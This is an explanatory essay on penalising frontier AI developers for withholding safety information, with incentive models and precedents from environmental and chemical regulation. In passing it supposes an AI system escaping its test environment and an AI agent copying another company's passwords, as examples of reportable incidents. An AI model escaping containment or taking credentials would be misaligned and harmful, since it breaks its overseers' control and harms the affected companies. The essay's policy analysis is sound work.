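# Penalising AI developers for missing safety information instead of unsafe outcomes

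## Why punish missing information rather than harm

Governments can punish an AI company for the damage its models do or for withholding information about what those models have done. Under the first approach, a court might make a developer pay for the damage when its model helps criminals shut down a hospital network. Under the second, a regulator might fine a developer for not reporting that its model got out of the sealed computer system where staff were testing it, even if nobody was harmed. Some scholars and lawmakers want to regulate frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, mainly through fines for withholding information, at least until people know enough to write good safety rules.

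The hospital case ends in an outcome penalty, which is a fine or damages that a company pays because harm occurred or because it missed a required level of safety. An information duty is a legal duty to produce, publish or hand over information, such as an incident report or a test result. The fine for breaking it is a non-reporting penalty, which the silent company pays even though its model hurt nobody. Information duties are one kind of information-forcing rule, which lawmakers or judges design to make whoever holds information, or could get it cheaply, reveal or create it.

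For frontier developers the duties come in four kinds:

- Publish a safety framework, the developer's own document saying how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Anyone can check whether one exists.
- Report incidents. These can include near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Often only the company knows that there is anything to report.
- Run evaluations, meaning tests of what a model can do and how it behaves, and disclose the results. Here the company has to create knowledge that it may not have and may not want.
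- Give notice of capability jumps: marked rises in what a model can do, especially in a dangerous field such as biology or in AI research itself. Somebody has to decide what counts as a jump.

AI companies already publish some safety information voluntarily, but not very much, and they can stop when the news turns bad. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites an index that scored 14 major developers on transparency in 2024. On average, they scored 31% for what they disclosed about reducing risks and 15% for what they disclosed about their models' effects on the world.

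A law can also go beyond requiring information and require a safety process. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have made developers take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500 million. As Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) explain in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, it would also have let the state's attorney general seek damages when a developer's carelessness led to such harm. Under a pure information duty, the same developer would only have to disclose what care it takes. The two kinds of duty sometimes overlap. A duty to run evaluations requires action, though it produces only information, and a law can punish a company for departing from the framework it published, as California's later SB 53 does.

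### The case for fining silence

The case for penalising missing information starts from the fact that nobody yet knows enough to write detailed safety rules for frontier models. To write a good rule, a regulator has to know what can go wrong and which precautions help. Where people know these things, detailed rules work well. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of California's building code, which caps the height of a stair at 7.5 inches without stopping builders from putting up homes. SB 1047 applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, on the theory that more training compute makes a model more dangerous. In the month the bill was vetoed, OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability from a different kind of training and from taking longer to think about each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics,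 yet Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

According to Bommasani and colleagues, AI companies have the fullest picture of their own models but cannot fully understand the risks alone. Companies would therefore have to run tests they might otherwise skip, as well as hand over their files. Incident reports are particularly attractive because a regulator can define an incident by the damage or danger involved and learn the causes from the reports, without having to list every hazard in advance.

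All this counts against detailed safety standards, but it seems to favour making developers pay for whatever harm they cause, since the developer, who knows most, would then choose the precautions. However, a company cannot lose more than it has. A developer worth $100 billion loses the same amount whether its model does $100 billion of damage or ten times as much, so liability for damage beyond that point gives it no further reason to be careful. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It has happened on a smaller scale. *Commons Ignorance* (Wagner 2004) mentions the bankruptcies of Johns-Manville, over asbestos, and of A.H. Robins, over a contraceptive device, the Dalkon Shield. After an engineered pandemic, or if people lost control of a powerful AI system, there might be no working court to collect anything.

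Even a company that can pay may pay very late. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, but the four largest American tobacco companies didn't sign their settlement with the states until 1998, after decades of deaths. Its estimated cost was $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. On its own, though, the worry about late or missing payment supports licensing, compulsory insurance or mandatory safety standards as much as a duty to report.

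A company breaches a duty to report on the day the deadline passes, whether or not anyone ever comes to harm, so the regulator can act that week. The regulator also does not have to prove that the model caused harm, which is where many claims for damages fail. In lawsuits over toxic products, Wagner observes, the injured person must prove that the product did the harm, and a manufacturer that never studied its product has deprived that person of the evidence. Near misses should also be much more common than catastrophes, so a regulator could enforce the duty repeatedly, with fines that companies can pay. This argument holds only if the regulator finds out that there was something to report and the expected fine exceeds what the company gains by staying silent.

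### From a broken crankshaft to AI policy

The idea of using an unwelcome rule to draw out information began in contract law. In *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case of 1854, a mill owner sued a shipper for the profits he lost when a replacement crankshaft arrived late. The court refused to award them because the shipper had not known how much depended on the delivery. In their 1989 article *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*, Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner called this kind of rule a penalty default, meaning a fallback rule that one side dislikes and can avoid by disclosing what it knows. A mill owner who wants his profits covered has to tell the shipper how much he could lose, and the shipper can then charge more or take more care.

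Karkkainen (2006), in *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation*, applied the idea to pollution. His model case is Proposition 65, which California's voters adopted in 1986 and which requires businesses to warn anyone they expose to listed chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm. Businesses that fail to warn face penalties of up to $2,500 a day for each violation, and private citizens can sue them. A business is exempt if it can show that the exposure poses no significant risk, which for carcinogens means at most one extra case of cancer among 100,000 people exposed for a lifetime. The polluter therefore has to find out whether a chemical is dangerous, whereas normally the state would have to prove the danger before restricting it.

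Karkkainen cites an estimate by David Roe, one of the measure's drafters, that air emissions of carcinogens fell by 85% in California between 1988 and 1997, against 50% nationally. Ordinary pollution rules and changing habits in industry may explain part of the gap. The federal Toxics Release Inventory also raised hopes for disclosure in those years, because it only required companies to reveal their releases of certain chemicals, yet seemed to reduce pollution. According to *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, an article in the California Law Review, many people called regulation by information the third wave of environmental law.

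A penalty default gives an AI company a reason to find missing safety information, because the company remains subject to a harsh rule while it knows nothing. A plain fine for failing to report what it knows doesn't create this incentive, since a company that knows nothing has nothing to report.

Wagner explains why a company might prefer not to research the safety of its products. Safety research is expensive and rarely settles the question. A clean result rules out only a few kinds of harm under the conditions of the test, while a bad result has lasting effects. Customers seldom reward a manufacturer for testing because they cannot easily check or compare its safety claims, and plaintiffs' lawyers can use whatever the research finds. One of her examples is toxic shock syndrome, a sometimes fatal illness that investigators linked to tampons in 1980. Johnson & Johnson had received 150 of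 the more serious complaints about its tampons since 1975, but by the time a case came to trial it had still not studied whether tampons were linked to vaginal infection. Government scientists identified the bacterium responsible within three to four weeks of starting their second study. Too little testing can also expose a company to liability. Merrell Dow faced early liability over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, because it had tested the drug so little, though later evidence largely cleared it.

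Wagner's boldest proposal was for Congress to require companies to report all health-related information about their products and wastes, with civil and criminal sanctions for anyone involved in concealing it. A more modest version would widen the existing duties to report adverse effects so that they also covered scientists hired by a manufacturer under a secrecy agreement. She described such correctives as only a beginning.

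*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) is an early and detailed proposal for what AI developers should report. At the time, an executive order by President Biden, since rescinded, required developers to give the federal government information about their most powerful models but did not specify exactly what the reports should contain. The paper's list covers the results of safety evaluations, incidents and near misses, and evidence of dangerous capabilities such as deception or help with weapons. Developers would share this information with governments, other developers and outside experts, but would give commercially sensitive details of how they build their models only to governments.

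Kolt and colleagues sketched a voluntary route and a legal one. On the voluntary route, companies would pay a deposit and get it back gradually for taking part in good faith. On the legal route, the state would punish negligent or deliberate misreporting and offer safe harbours, which protect those who report from some or all penalties for what they report. They also anticipated Wagner's problem, that a duty to disclose test results might deter some developers from testing rigorously. They proposed only reporting, but they wanted officials to use the reports to decide what else to require.

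The California Report on Frontier AI Policy followed in June 2025 and had more political weight behind it. Newsom had requested it in the month he vetoed SB 1047, and three well-known figures led the work: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The report endorses no bill. It warns that acting on thin evidence may produce useless rules, while waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared. It therefore recommends policies that generate evidence. Developers would publish more about their safety practices, security and pre-release testing. The law would protect whistleblowers and outside researchers who probe models for flaws. Companies can now threaten those researchers with bans or legal action.

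Bommasani and colleagues also recommended incident reporting, compulsory for developers and voluntary for users. Reporting would begin with a short list of harms, because important reports tend to get overlooked in systems that collect everything. They called this a "critical first step" towards weighing the costs and benefits of regulation. They expected trouble with compliance, since doctors and others often fail to report bad reactions to vaccines even where the law requires it, so they suggested safe harbours and other incentives to report. They also conceded the main objection to the strategy, that information does not by itself make anything safer. They therefore wanted outside checks on what companies disclose and a plan for acting on it.

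Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing a month later, focused mostly on whom the law should cover. They suggested that it cover companies rather than models. A statute might apply, for instance, to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Developers constantly adjust, combine and extend their models, so a law that requires a disclosure with each new model has to define what counts as new. A covered company could instead disclose at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or running. Between those dates, it would disclose any decision likely to increase capability substantially.

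They treated transparency duties as the minimum. The further measures they listed were independent auditors, a chief risk officer who answers to the board and, at the strictest, the licences and constant inspections required of nuclear power plants. They took no position on how far to go, and said they might disagree with each other. They argued more firmly against a law that applies only once a developer's models have shown dangerous properties. Such a law would give developers a reason not to investigate those properties, at a time when the public depends on them to do so. A spending threshold avoids this problem because a company's budget doesn't change with its test results.

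## When reporting pays: a worked model of disclosure penalties

Safety information prevents harm only if a company looks for problems and reports what it finds, and somebody acts on the report. A simple model can show what each step costs the people who have to take it. The sums and probabilities in the model are illustrative and do not describe any real company.

### Telling

Suppose an AI system gets out of a developer's test environment, does no damage, and nobody outside the company notices. If the developer reports this, it pays the cost of being known, R. That covers everything it loses because the event comes to light: lawsuits, a delayed release, lost trust and any penalty for the conduct itself. If the developer stays silent, there is a probability q that the event comes out anyway, perhaps through an employee or a victim. The developer then pays R plus the non-reporting penalty,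 N. Silence therefore costs q(R + N) on average, and reporting pays when

N ≥ R(1 − q)/q.

Suppose reporting costs a developer $50 million (R) and the chance of discovery if it stays silent is 20% (q). Without a penalty for silence, the developer would lose an average of $10 million by not reporting. The penalty has to exceed $200 million to make reporting cheaper. If the chance of discovery is 90%, a penalty of about $5.6 million is enough.

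| Chance of discovery | Penalty needed when R is $50 million | Largest R worth reporting when the penalty is $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $950 million | about $53,000 |
| 20% | $200 million | $250,000 |
| 50% | $50 million | $1 million |
| 90% | about $5.6 million | $9 million |

The last column matters because California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. At that cap, a developer with a 20% chance of being discovered would save money by reporting an event only if admitting it cost less than $250,000, and a single lawsuit could cost more than that. Raising the chance of discovery to 50% cuts the penalty needed to make reporting the cheaper choice by three quarters, so protecting whistleblowers and spot-checking developers' records may achieve more than raising the cap.

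Real managers also care about things the formula leaves out. Some will report because they think they should, or because they fear being prosecuted themselves. Customers may also forgive an incident more readily than a cover-up, which would make a failed cover-up more expensive, just as a larger fine would.

The state can encourage reporting by reducing the penalty for those who report instead of raising it for those who stay silent. The standard analysis is Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). In their model, an agency examines people at random and fines anyone it finds has committed a harmful act. Someone facing a 20% chance of a $10 million fine expects to pay $2 million, so the agency can offer a certain fine of $2 million to anyone who comes forward. The expected fine is unchanged, so the same people commit the act as before. The agency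 saves money by not having to examine people who report themselves, and people who dislike risk are better off paying a known amount. The discount has to grow as detection becomes less likely. Kaplow and Shavell thought that actual discounts were often too small.

In this model the state can threaten very harsh punishment for silence at almost no cost, because every guilty person confesses and so avoids it. Under the US federal statute on hazardous releases, for example, a polluter who fails to report a release can face fines or prison on top of any penalty for the release itself. But Kaplow and Shavell point out that once examiners make mistakes, the only people who suffer the harsh punishment are innocent. A developer facing a $200 million penalty for silence would have a lot to fear from honestly misjudging whether an event was reportable. It would probably protect itself by reporting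 everything, and the important reports could get lost, as Bommasani and colleagues warned.

Discounts have a different weakness when applied to frontier developers. With R at $50 million, q at 0.2 and a penalty of $1 million, silence costs $10.2 million, so a safe harbour would have to cut the cost of reporting from $50 million to that level. A government can waive its own fines and might stop plaintiffs from using the report in court, but it can't make customers stay. If $15 million of the loss comes from customers leaving, silence is still cheaper even with a complete legal amnesty. After a near miss, the developer may have broken no rule except the duty to report, so there may be no fine to waive. Confidential reporting would reduce the commercial loss, but the public would learn less.

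The two approaches also affect how hard a company tries to avoid incidents. A company that intends to stay silent, and faces no penalty for it, expects an incident to cost $10 million. If a large penalty for silence makes it report, the same incident costs $50 million, so it has five times as much reason to prevent one. A discount set as Kaplow and Shavell recommend doesn't change that incentive. A larger discount would bring in reports but make companies somewhat less careful.

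Early reports also allow early repairs. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, observes that firms which keep quiet clean up only when the authorities catch them. At a 20% chance of discovery, firms would never clean up four out of five hidden problems. If an AI agent has copied another company's passwords, for example, that company won't know to change them until somebody tells it.

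Kaplow and Shavell list several reasons why people fail to report even when the law seems to make it worthwhile. The discount may be too small, or people may underestimate the chance of getting caught or not realise that they have done anything reportable. Others know from their own circumstances that they are unlikely to be caught. This last reason is probably the biggest problem with AI developers, because a company can usually tell which incidents left traces outside its own systems. It would report those, since other people may already have noticed them, and leave out the purely internal ones, so the regulator would learn most about the incidents it was most likely to hear of anyway.

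### Looking

A developer that doesn't yet know whether it has a problem must decide whether to test for one. Suppose a test costs $2 million and has a 30% chance of finding something the developer must report, at a cost of $50 million. The expected cost of testing is $2 million plus 30% of $50 million, or $17 million. If nobody requires the test, a developer that skips it breaks no rule, because it has nothing to report. If the problem has a 20% chance of surfacing anyway, the expected cost of skipping the test is 0.3 × 0.2 × $50 million, or $3 million, which is far less than $17 million.

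A heavier non-reporting penalty makes this worse. With no penalty for silence, a developer that runs the test and hides a bad result expects to lose $5 million: $2 million for the test, plus a 30% chance of the $10 million that silence costs. Once the penalty is high enough to make the developer report, it expects to lose $17 million by testing. A duty to report without a duty to test therefore gives developers a reason not to test, and better enforcement strengthens that reason.

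Developers do have their own reasons to test. Finding a flaw before release can save them far more than $17 million, and they need to know what their models can do in order to sell them. The incentive not to test is strongest where a result would be embarrassing and commercially useless.

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, analysed the same problem in corporate crime. American law generally holds a company liable for crimes its employees commit on the job, however hard it tried to stop them. Policing its staff reduces what the company pays by deterring some crimes, but increases it by helping the government find the rest. The usual assumption that a large enough fine would make the company police its staff overlooked this second effect.

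*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) gives an example in which monitoring staff prevents offences but leaves the company worse off. If the company does not monitor, five employees commit an offence and the government detects each offence with a probability of one in five, so the company pays one fine on average. If it does monitor, only three employees offend, but the chance of detecting each offence rises to one in two, so the company pays one and a half fines on average, plus the cost of monitoring. Doubling the fine doubles the average amount the company pays in fines in both cases, so no fine is large enough to make it monitor.

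One of their cases is a brokerage that considers recording its brokers' phone calls to catch fraud. The recordings would deter some dishonest brokers, but the government could obtain them and use them against the firm. In its case against the securities firm Princeton Newport, the government used the firm's own documents and tapes. An AI developer that logs and reviews what its AI agents do inside the company is in much the same position.

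Arlen and Kraakman's answer is to penalise the failure to monitor. If a company expects to be fined twice the cost of proper monitoring for not doing it, it will monitor because that costs less. But a company that monitors properly pays nothing for the harm that still occurs, so it takes on too much risky business. They therefore preferred to combine duties to monitor and report, and a large discount for companies that fulfil them, with substantial liability for the harm that remains.

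For a frontier developer, the equivalent is a duty to run evaluations and file the results. This is much easier to enforce than a duty to report incidents, because a regulator can keep a list of companies that owe a filing and notice on the due date that one is missing, whereas it may never hear of an unreported incident. Since discovery is almost certain, a penalty of a little over $17 million is enough to make the test worth running, compared with $200 million for the hidden incident. A single fine of $1 million would be too small, but a fine of $100,000 for each day the filing was late would pass $17 million in less than six months.

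But the developer can also comply by running a test that is unlikely to find anything. If a weaker test also costs $2 million but has only a 3% chance of turning up a reportable problem, its expected cost is $3.5 million instead of $17 million. The regulator then has to judge whether a test was good enough, even though it relied on information duties because it lacked expertise. That is probably still easier than deciding how to make the model safe. Arlen and Kraakman accept that courts will sometimes set the standard for monitoring too high or too low, but argue that even a badly specified duty produces some monitoring where ordinary liability may produce none.

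US federal sentencing guidelines adopted in 1991 reduce the fine for a convicted company that had an effective compliance programme, reported its own offence or cooperated with investigators. Arlen (2012) argues in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* that the reductions were too small to make up for the greater chance of punishment that these steps created, especially at large companies whose managers had taken part in the crime. Those are the crimes the government finds hardest to detect without the company's help. Arlen also cites evidence that crimes at publicly held companies lasted as long after the guidelines as before. In 1999 the Justice Department began offering a much bigger discount by encouraging prosecutors not to charge cooperative companies at all.

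### What companies disclosed to the EPA

The best-studied penalty discount for companies that report their own violations is the Audit Policy of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In several well-known cases, companies had received significant fines after discovering that practices they thought harmless were causing illegal emissions and telling regulators. Industry asked for protection, and some states passed laws to keep companies' internal audits out of court. In 1995 the EPA offered the Audit Policy as a milder alternative.

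*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) describes the EPA's terms for companies that disclose their own violations. An EPA fine has a punitive part and a part that takes back what the company gained by breaking the rule. The EPA waives the whole punitive part if the company finds the violation through systematic auditing, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it within 60. It waives 75% of it if the company finds the violation some other way. In both cases the EPA can still collect the gains. Repeated violations and those that caused or may cause serious harm don't qualify.

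By October 1999 about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and the EPA presented this as a success. Pfaff and Sanchirico coded 137 disclosure cases from 1994 to 1999, covering about 3,400 violations, and compared them with thousands of cases the EPA had found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the violations disclosed under the Audit Policy and 17.0% of those found through ordinary enforcement. In one batch of 600 violations that the EPA publicised, 511 were failures by the telephone company GTE to notify the authorities of batteries containing sulphuric acid.

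A paperwork violation can be serious, for instance if firefighters don't know what is stored in a burning building. Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore also compared the fines the EPA had proposed before any discount. These were lower in the self-reported cases too, which suggests that those violations were minor.

This matches the model's prediction that, when the reward for reporting is small, companies disclose what they have little to lose by admitting. But the terms of the policy explain part of this pattern. The EPA excluded violations that could cause serious harm, and a company that had saved money by not controlling its emissions would still have had to hand over the savings. The figures don't distinguish companies that were unwilling to report serious violations from companies that would have gained little or nothing by reporting them. They do show that a regulator can collect thousands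 of disclosures and learn very little about pollution.

Researchers disagree about whether inspections lead to more disclosures. *Coerced Confessions Self Policing in the Shadow of the Regulator* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that the EPA had to put substantial resources into enforcement to get companies to take part in its self-policing policy. *Corporate self policing and the environment* (Criminology, 2006) found no such effect when it compared all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that did not but were caught breaking an environmental law in the same period. It also found that large companies used the policy more than small ones, and mostly for reporting violations.

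The choice of comparison group may explain the disagreement. Inspectors had presumably caught many of the 551 companies that didn't disclose, so inspected companies would be overrepresented in that group, which could hide a real tendency for inspections to encourage disclosure. Short and Toffel's result also fits the theory better, since a company that expects never to be caught gains nothing from a reduced penalty. *Creating incentives for industry self-policing* (2000), an economic evaluation of the Audit Policy, likewise concluded that self-policing reduces the need for inspections but doesn't remove it, because companies come forward only under a credible threat.

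Compliance may improve after disclosure. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, Short found that companies that commit to policing themselves later comply better under certain conditions.

These studies all concern a voluntary discount, so they don't show how well a large penalty for not reporting would work. They do suggest that a safe harbour on its own will mostly attract minor disclosures. The EPA also had inspectors who could measure what came out of a factory, and a regulator of frontier developers would need some comparable way of getting information for itself.

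### Acting

Even complete and honest reports are useful only if they change what somebody does. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a flaw that would cause $10 billion of harm, and that halting the release would prevent the harm but cost $2 billion. Without further information, it is better to release the model, because the expected harm is only $1 billion. With a perfect test, the person in charge would halt the release only if the flaw was present, which would cost $0.2 billion on average. The test reduces the expected loss from $1 billion to $0.2 billion, so it is worth $0.8 billion to someone who can order the halt. If nobody can, the release goes ahead whatever the test finds, and the test is worth nothing.

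Real evaluations are sometimes wrong. If the test misses a fifth of dangerous flaws and wrongly flags a tenth of safe models, its value falls from $0.8 billion to $0.46 billion. That is still far more than the $17 million a test cost the developer in the earlier example, so a company could sensibly skip a test whose value to everyone else was many times its cost.

The chances of success at each step also multiply. If there is a 50% chance that the developer looks, a 50% chance that it reports what it finds and a 50% chance that somebody acts in time, the perfect test delivers an eighth of its value, or $0.1 billion.

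The developer can always order the halt itself, but whether it wants to depends on how much of the harm it would have to pay for. If it expects to pay for only $1 billion of the $10 billion, it won't spend $2 billion on a halt, and a duty to report won't change that unless publicity adds to its losses. Other people can sometimes use the information even when nobody can stop the release. Hospitals might disconnect vulnerable equipment, though this works only for hazards that potential victims can guard against. Legislators might give a regulator the power to intervene next time, which would be too late for the model in question.

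### Liability and the firm that cannot pay

Making developers pay for the harm they cause would give them a reason to act on what they know, but that reason is weaker when the harm could exceed their assets. This is the judgment-proof problem. If a developer has $100 billion in assets and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer can lose only $100 billion, so its expected payment is $1 billion. It would turn down a $3 billion precaution that removed the danger, even though the precaution would prevent $10 billion in expected harm.

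Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, developed the theory that companies that couldn't pay for the harm they might cause take too little care and also take up dangerous activities they would avoid if they had to bear the full cost. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

The problem is less severe if the law makes a company pay only when it was careless, because a careful company then owes nothing. Suppose a precaution costing $0.8 billion would halve the developer's chance of causing the $1 trillion disaster. If the developer must pay for any harm it causes, the precaution saves it $0.5 billion, so it doesn't take the precaution. If taking the precaution frees it from liability, it saves $1 billion, so it does. The $3 billion precaution is too expensive under either rule. But a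 court would have to know which precautions a careful developer takes, and there is little agreement on that for frontier models.

Compulsory insurance is the obvious remedy, since a company that would rather risk bankruptcy has little reason to insure voluntarily. Full cover for the developer in the example would cost at least $10 billion a year if the 1% risk recurred annually, and the insurer would need access to $1 trillion. Shavell adds that insurance improves safety only if insurers can see how careful their customers are. If they can't, an insured company may take less care than one that stands to lose everything it owns. Shavell (2005) notes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that requiring companies to hold a minimum level of assets can keep out some that have few assets but ought to be allowed to operate. Direct safety regulation avoids these difficulties,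 but its effectiveness is limited by what the regulator knows.

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, names four things that decide between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. Frontier AI developers know more than regulators, which favours liability, but they couldn't pay for the worst harms and might escape suit for others, which favours regulation. Shavell (2012), comparing regulation with liability for carelessness, notes that liability is cheaper to run in one respect, because courts examine a company's conduct only after something has gone wrong. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concludes that using both is generally best, since each has gaps. Information duties can support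 both by giving regulators information about the risks and victims evidence for a lawsuit.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has made the most developed case for relying on liability, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Weil accepts that no court can collect damages after a catastrophe, so he proposes that courts make developers pay for the risk earlier, when a model causes a smaller harm that could have been much worse. Courts would add punitive damages to ordinary compensation, in proportion to the catastrophic risk the developer took, and victims wouldn't have to prove malice or recklessness.

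In the trillion-dollar example, the developer ignores $9 billion of the $10 billion in expected harm. Suppose the same lack of care also has a 50% chance of causing some smaller, related accident. If a court adds $18 billion to the damages for that accident, the developer expects to pay the missing $9 billion and has a reason to buy the $3 billion precaution. The developer, rather than a regulator, has to identify the hazard in advance and decide how to prevent it, and it may well think of precautions that a regulator would have missed. Unlike a duty to report, the threat of added damages also gives the developer a reason to halt a dangerous release before anyone orders it to.

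The court still has to estimate how likely the catastrophe was. If the right figure was 0.1% instead of 1%, the additional damages should be $1.8 billion, not $18 billion. The two sides' experts would no doubt disagree by at least a factor of ten. The developer's own test results would often be the best evidence, if it had run the tests and kept the results.

Weil's approach also depends on the smaller harms becoming known. People usually notice when they have been hurt, but a hospital whose network has gone down may not know that an AI model helped the attackers, let alone which one. After a near miss, there may be no victim who could sue. If only one in five of the smaller accidents were traced to the developer, the $18 billion award would add $1.8 billion to what the developer expected to pay. To make up the difference, courts would have to award $90 billion, almost everything the company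 owns.

Large awards also make silence more attractive, because a developer that reports may have to pay them. With $18 billion at stake and a 20% chance of discovery, the penalty for not reporting would have to exceed $72 billion before the developer gained by reporting. Weil's proposal therefore makes the strong information duties it needs harder to enforce. Penalties on that scale seem unlikely, so a government that wanted both large awards and reporting would mainly have to raise the chance of discovery, through inspections, whistleblower protections and access to the developer's records.

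## Chemical makers and the duty to report health risks they discover

Since January 1977, section 8(e) of the 1976 Toxic Substances Control Act has required American chemical companies to tell the EPA about serious hazards they discover in their products. This is probably the closest older parallel to what lawmakers now want from frontier AI developers, because the government knew little about most chemicals on the market and much of the evidence was in company files. According to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*, Congress created the duty because some manufacturers had not promptly disclosed dangers, such as those of vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC plastic.

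### A duty to report without a duty to test

Section 8(e) requires anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical to inform the EPA immediately if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. They don't have to report if they know the EPA already has the information. The EPA first interpreted "immediately" as within 15 working days, and since 2003 it has allowed 30 calendar days. Companies must report emergencies such as toxic spills by telephone as soon as they know of them.

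The threshold for reporting is deliberately low. According to the EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991), preliminary results count because evidence can reasonably support a conclusion long before it proves it. A company should consider how serious the effect is and how likely it is, and the more serious the effect, the less the likelihood matters. If an animal study finds a significant increase in tumours or birth defects, the company should report it without first working out how many people are exposed to the chemical. The company should not consider the chemical's economic benefits when deciding whether to report.

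However, the duty covers only information that a company already possesses or knows about, and doesn't require it to search for more, according to the EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*, a 2026 statement justifying the paperwork that section 8(e) creates. In an average year between 2022 and 2024, only about 35 companies filed reports, and together they filed about 552. Nearly all were large or medium-sized companies, mainly because larger companies can afford toxicity tests. The EPA estimates that the duty places effectively no burden on most small companies.

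The model of reporting and testing predicts this gap, but the gap doesn't prove that section 8(e) discouraged testing, because the cost of the tests alone could explain it.

For its first four decades the Act gave the EPA only a weak power to fill this gap. The agency could require tests only if it found that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk or that people might have substantial exposure to it, so it needed some evidence before it could demand more. It also had to write a separate rule each time. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the results in *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994). EPA officials told the GAO that one rule could take 24 to 30 months and cost the agency between $68,500 and $234,000. By May 1994 the EPA had issued 30 such rules, covering 121 of the roughly 72,000 chemicals on its inventory, and companies had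 agreed to test another 289. The GAO also cited a 1984 National Research Council study that sampled the inventory and found no toxicity information for almost 80% of the chemicals.

Canada and Germany required manufacturers to run certain tests on every new chemical and more tests as production grew. American manufacturers told the GAO that a similar requirement could reduce research and innovation. The EPA had to write a rule before it could require tests until 2016, when Congress let it order them directly.

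### Fixed prices for late studies

By 1991, several enforcement cases had convinced the EPA that companies were holding studies they should have submitted. The companies replied that the agency's penalties were high enough to discourage anyone from searching old files. A company that searched might discover years of violations that nobody might otherwise have found.

In February 1991 the EPA responded with a one-time offer, the Compliance Audit Program. A company that signed up would search its files and pay a fixed penalty of $15,000 for each late study it submitted on effects in humans and $6,000 for each other late study, up to $1 million in total. The EPA warned that it would pursue violations by companies that stayed out.

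The first version of the agreement required companies to accept that every late study was a violation of the Act, which people suing them could have quoted in court. The EPA dropped this condition in April, in its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program Modification* (1991). Companies would now neither admit nor deny a violation, and the EPA would count only one prior offence against them, however many studies they sent in. The agency had therefore reduced both the penalty for late reporting and some of the harm to companies from having it known.

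The programme had 123 participating companies, which sent in about 10,500 submissions, according to the 2009 edition of the EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk* statement. The agency received 16,063 submissions in total between January 1977 and June 2005, so the programme produced nearly twice as many as the whole industry made outside it in that period.

Companies made about 85 submissions each on average. At $6,000 each, penalties for 10,500 late studies would have totalled about $63 million. The cap lowered the bill for the companies with the most to submit, and the higher rate for human studies raised it for others. The EPA announced the final settlements in October 1996, more than five years after making the offer.

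The programme is an imperfect natural experiment. Companies chose whether to join, and the EPA cut the penalties, threatened the companies that stayed out, dropped the admission of guilt and published new guidance, all within a few months, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. But the law had already required companies to submit these studies, and the EPA insisted that its reading of the law hadn't changed. The heavy penalties available under that law had failed to get the studies submitted, while lighter, predictable penalties combined with a threat succeeded.

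Companies mostly used the EPA's later Audit Policy to disclose paperwork violations. The 1991 programme was better at bringing out information about hazards, perhaps because the EPA asked for nothing else.

The number of submissions probably overstates how much the companies had been hiding. A company reached the $1 million cap with its 167th ordinary study and paid nothing for any after that. The EPA also kept the right to impose its normal penalties if a company decided that a study wasn't reportable and the agency later disagreed. A large company with hundreds of doubtful studies therefore had good reason to send them all, even though the EPA said it did not want companies to adopt a "data dump" strategy. A government that offered AI developers a similar deal for old incidents and test results could avoid this incentive by leaving out the cap, but the companies with the most to disclose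 would then be less likely to join.

Reporting seems to have improved afterwards. The EPA's total was 25,222 by mid-December 2025, which implies roughly 450 notices a year since 2005, compared with about 195 a year outside the programme before then. Companies may have become more willing to report, or they may have been running more tests.

### What counts as a substantial risk

Companies could reasonably defend some of their silence by saying that they couldn't always tell what they had to report. The EPA partly agreed, acknowledging in April 1991 that applying section 8(e) takes scientific judgement. The Chemical Manufacturers Association had asked for help with two difficult areas, damage to the nervous system and releases into the environment, and the EPA set up a panel of its own scientists to decide sample cases. The EPA promised to publish the answers in its *TSCA Section 8(e) Reporting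 Guide* (1991), which came out 14 years after the duty took effect.

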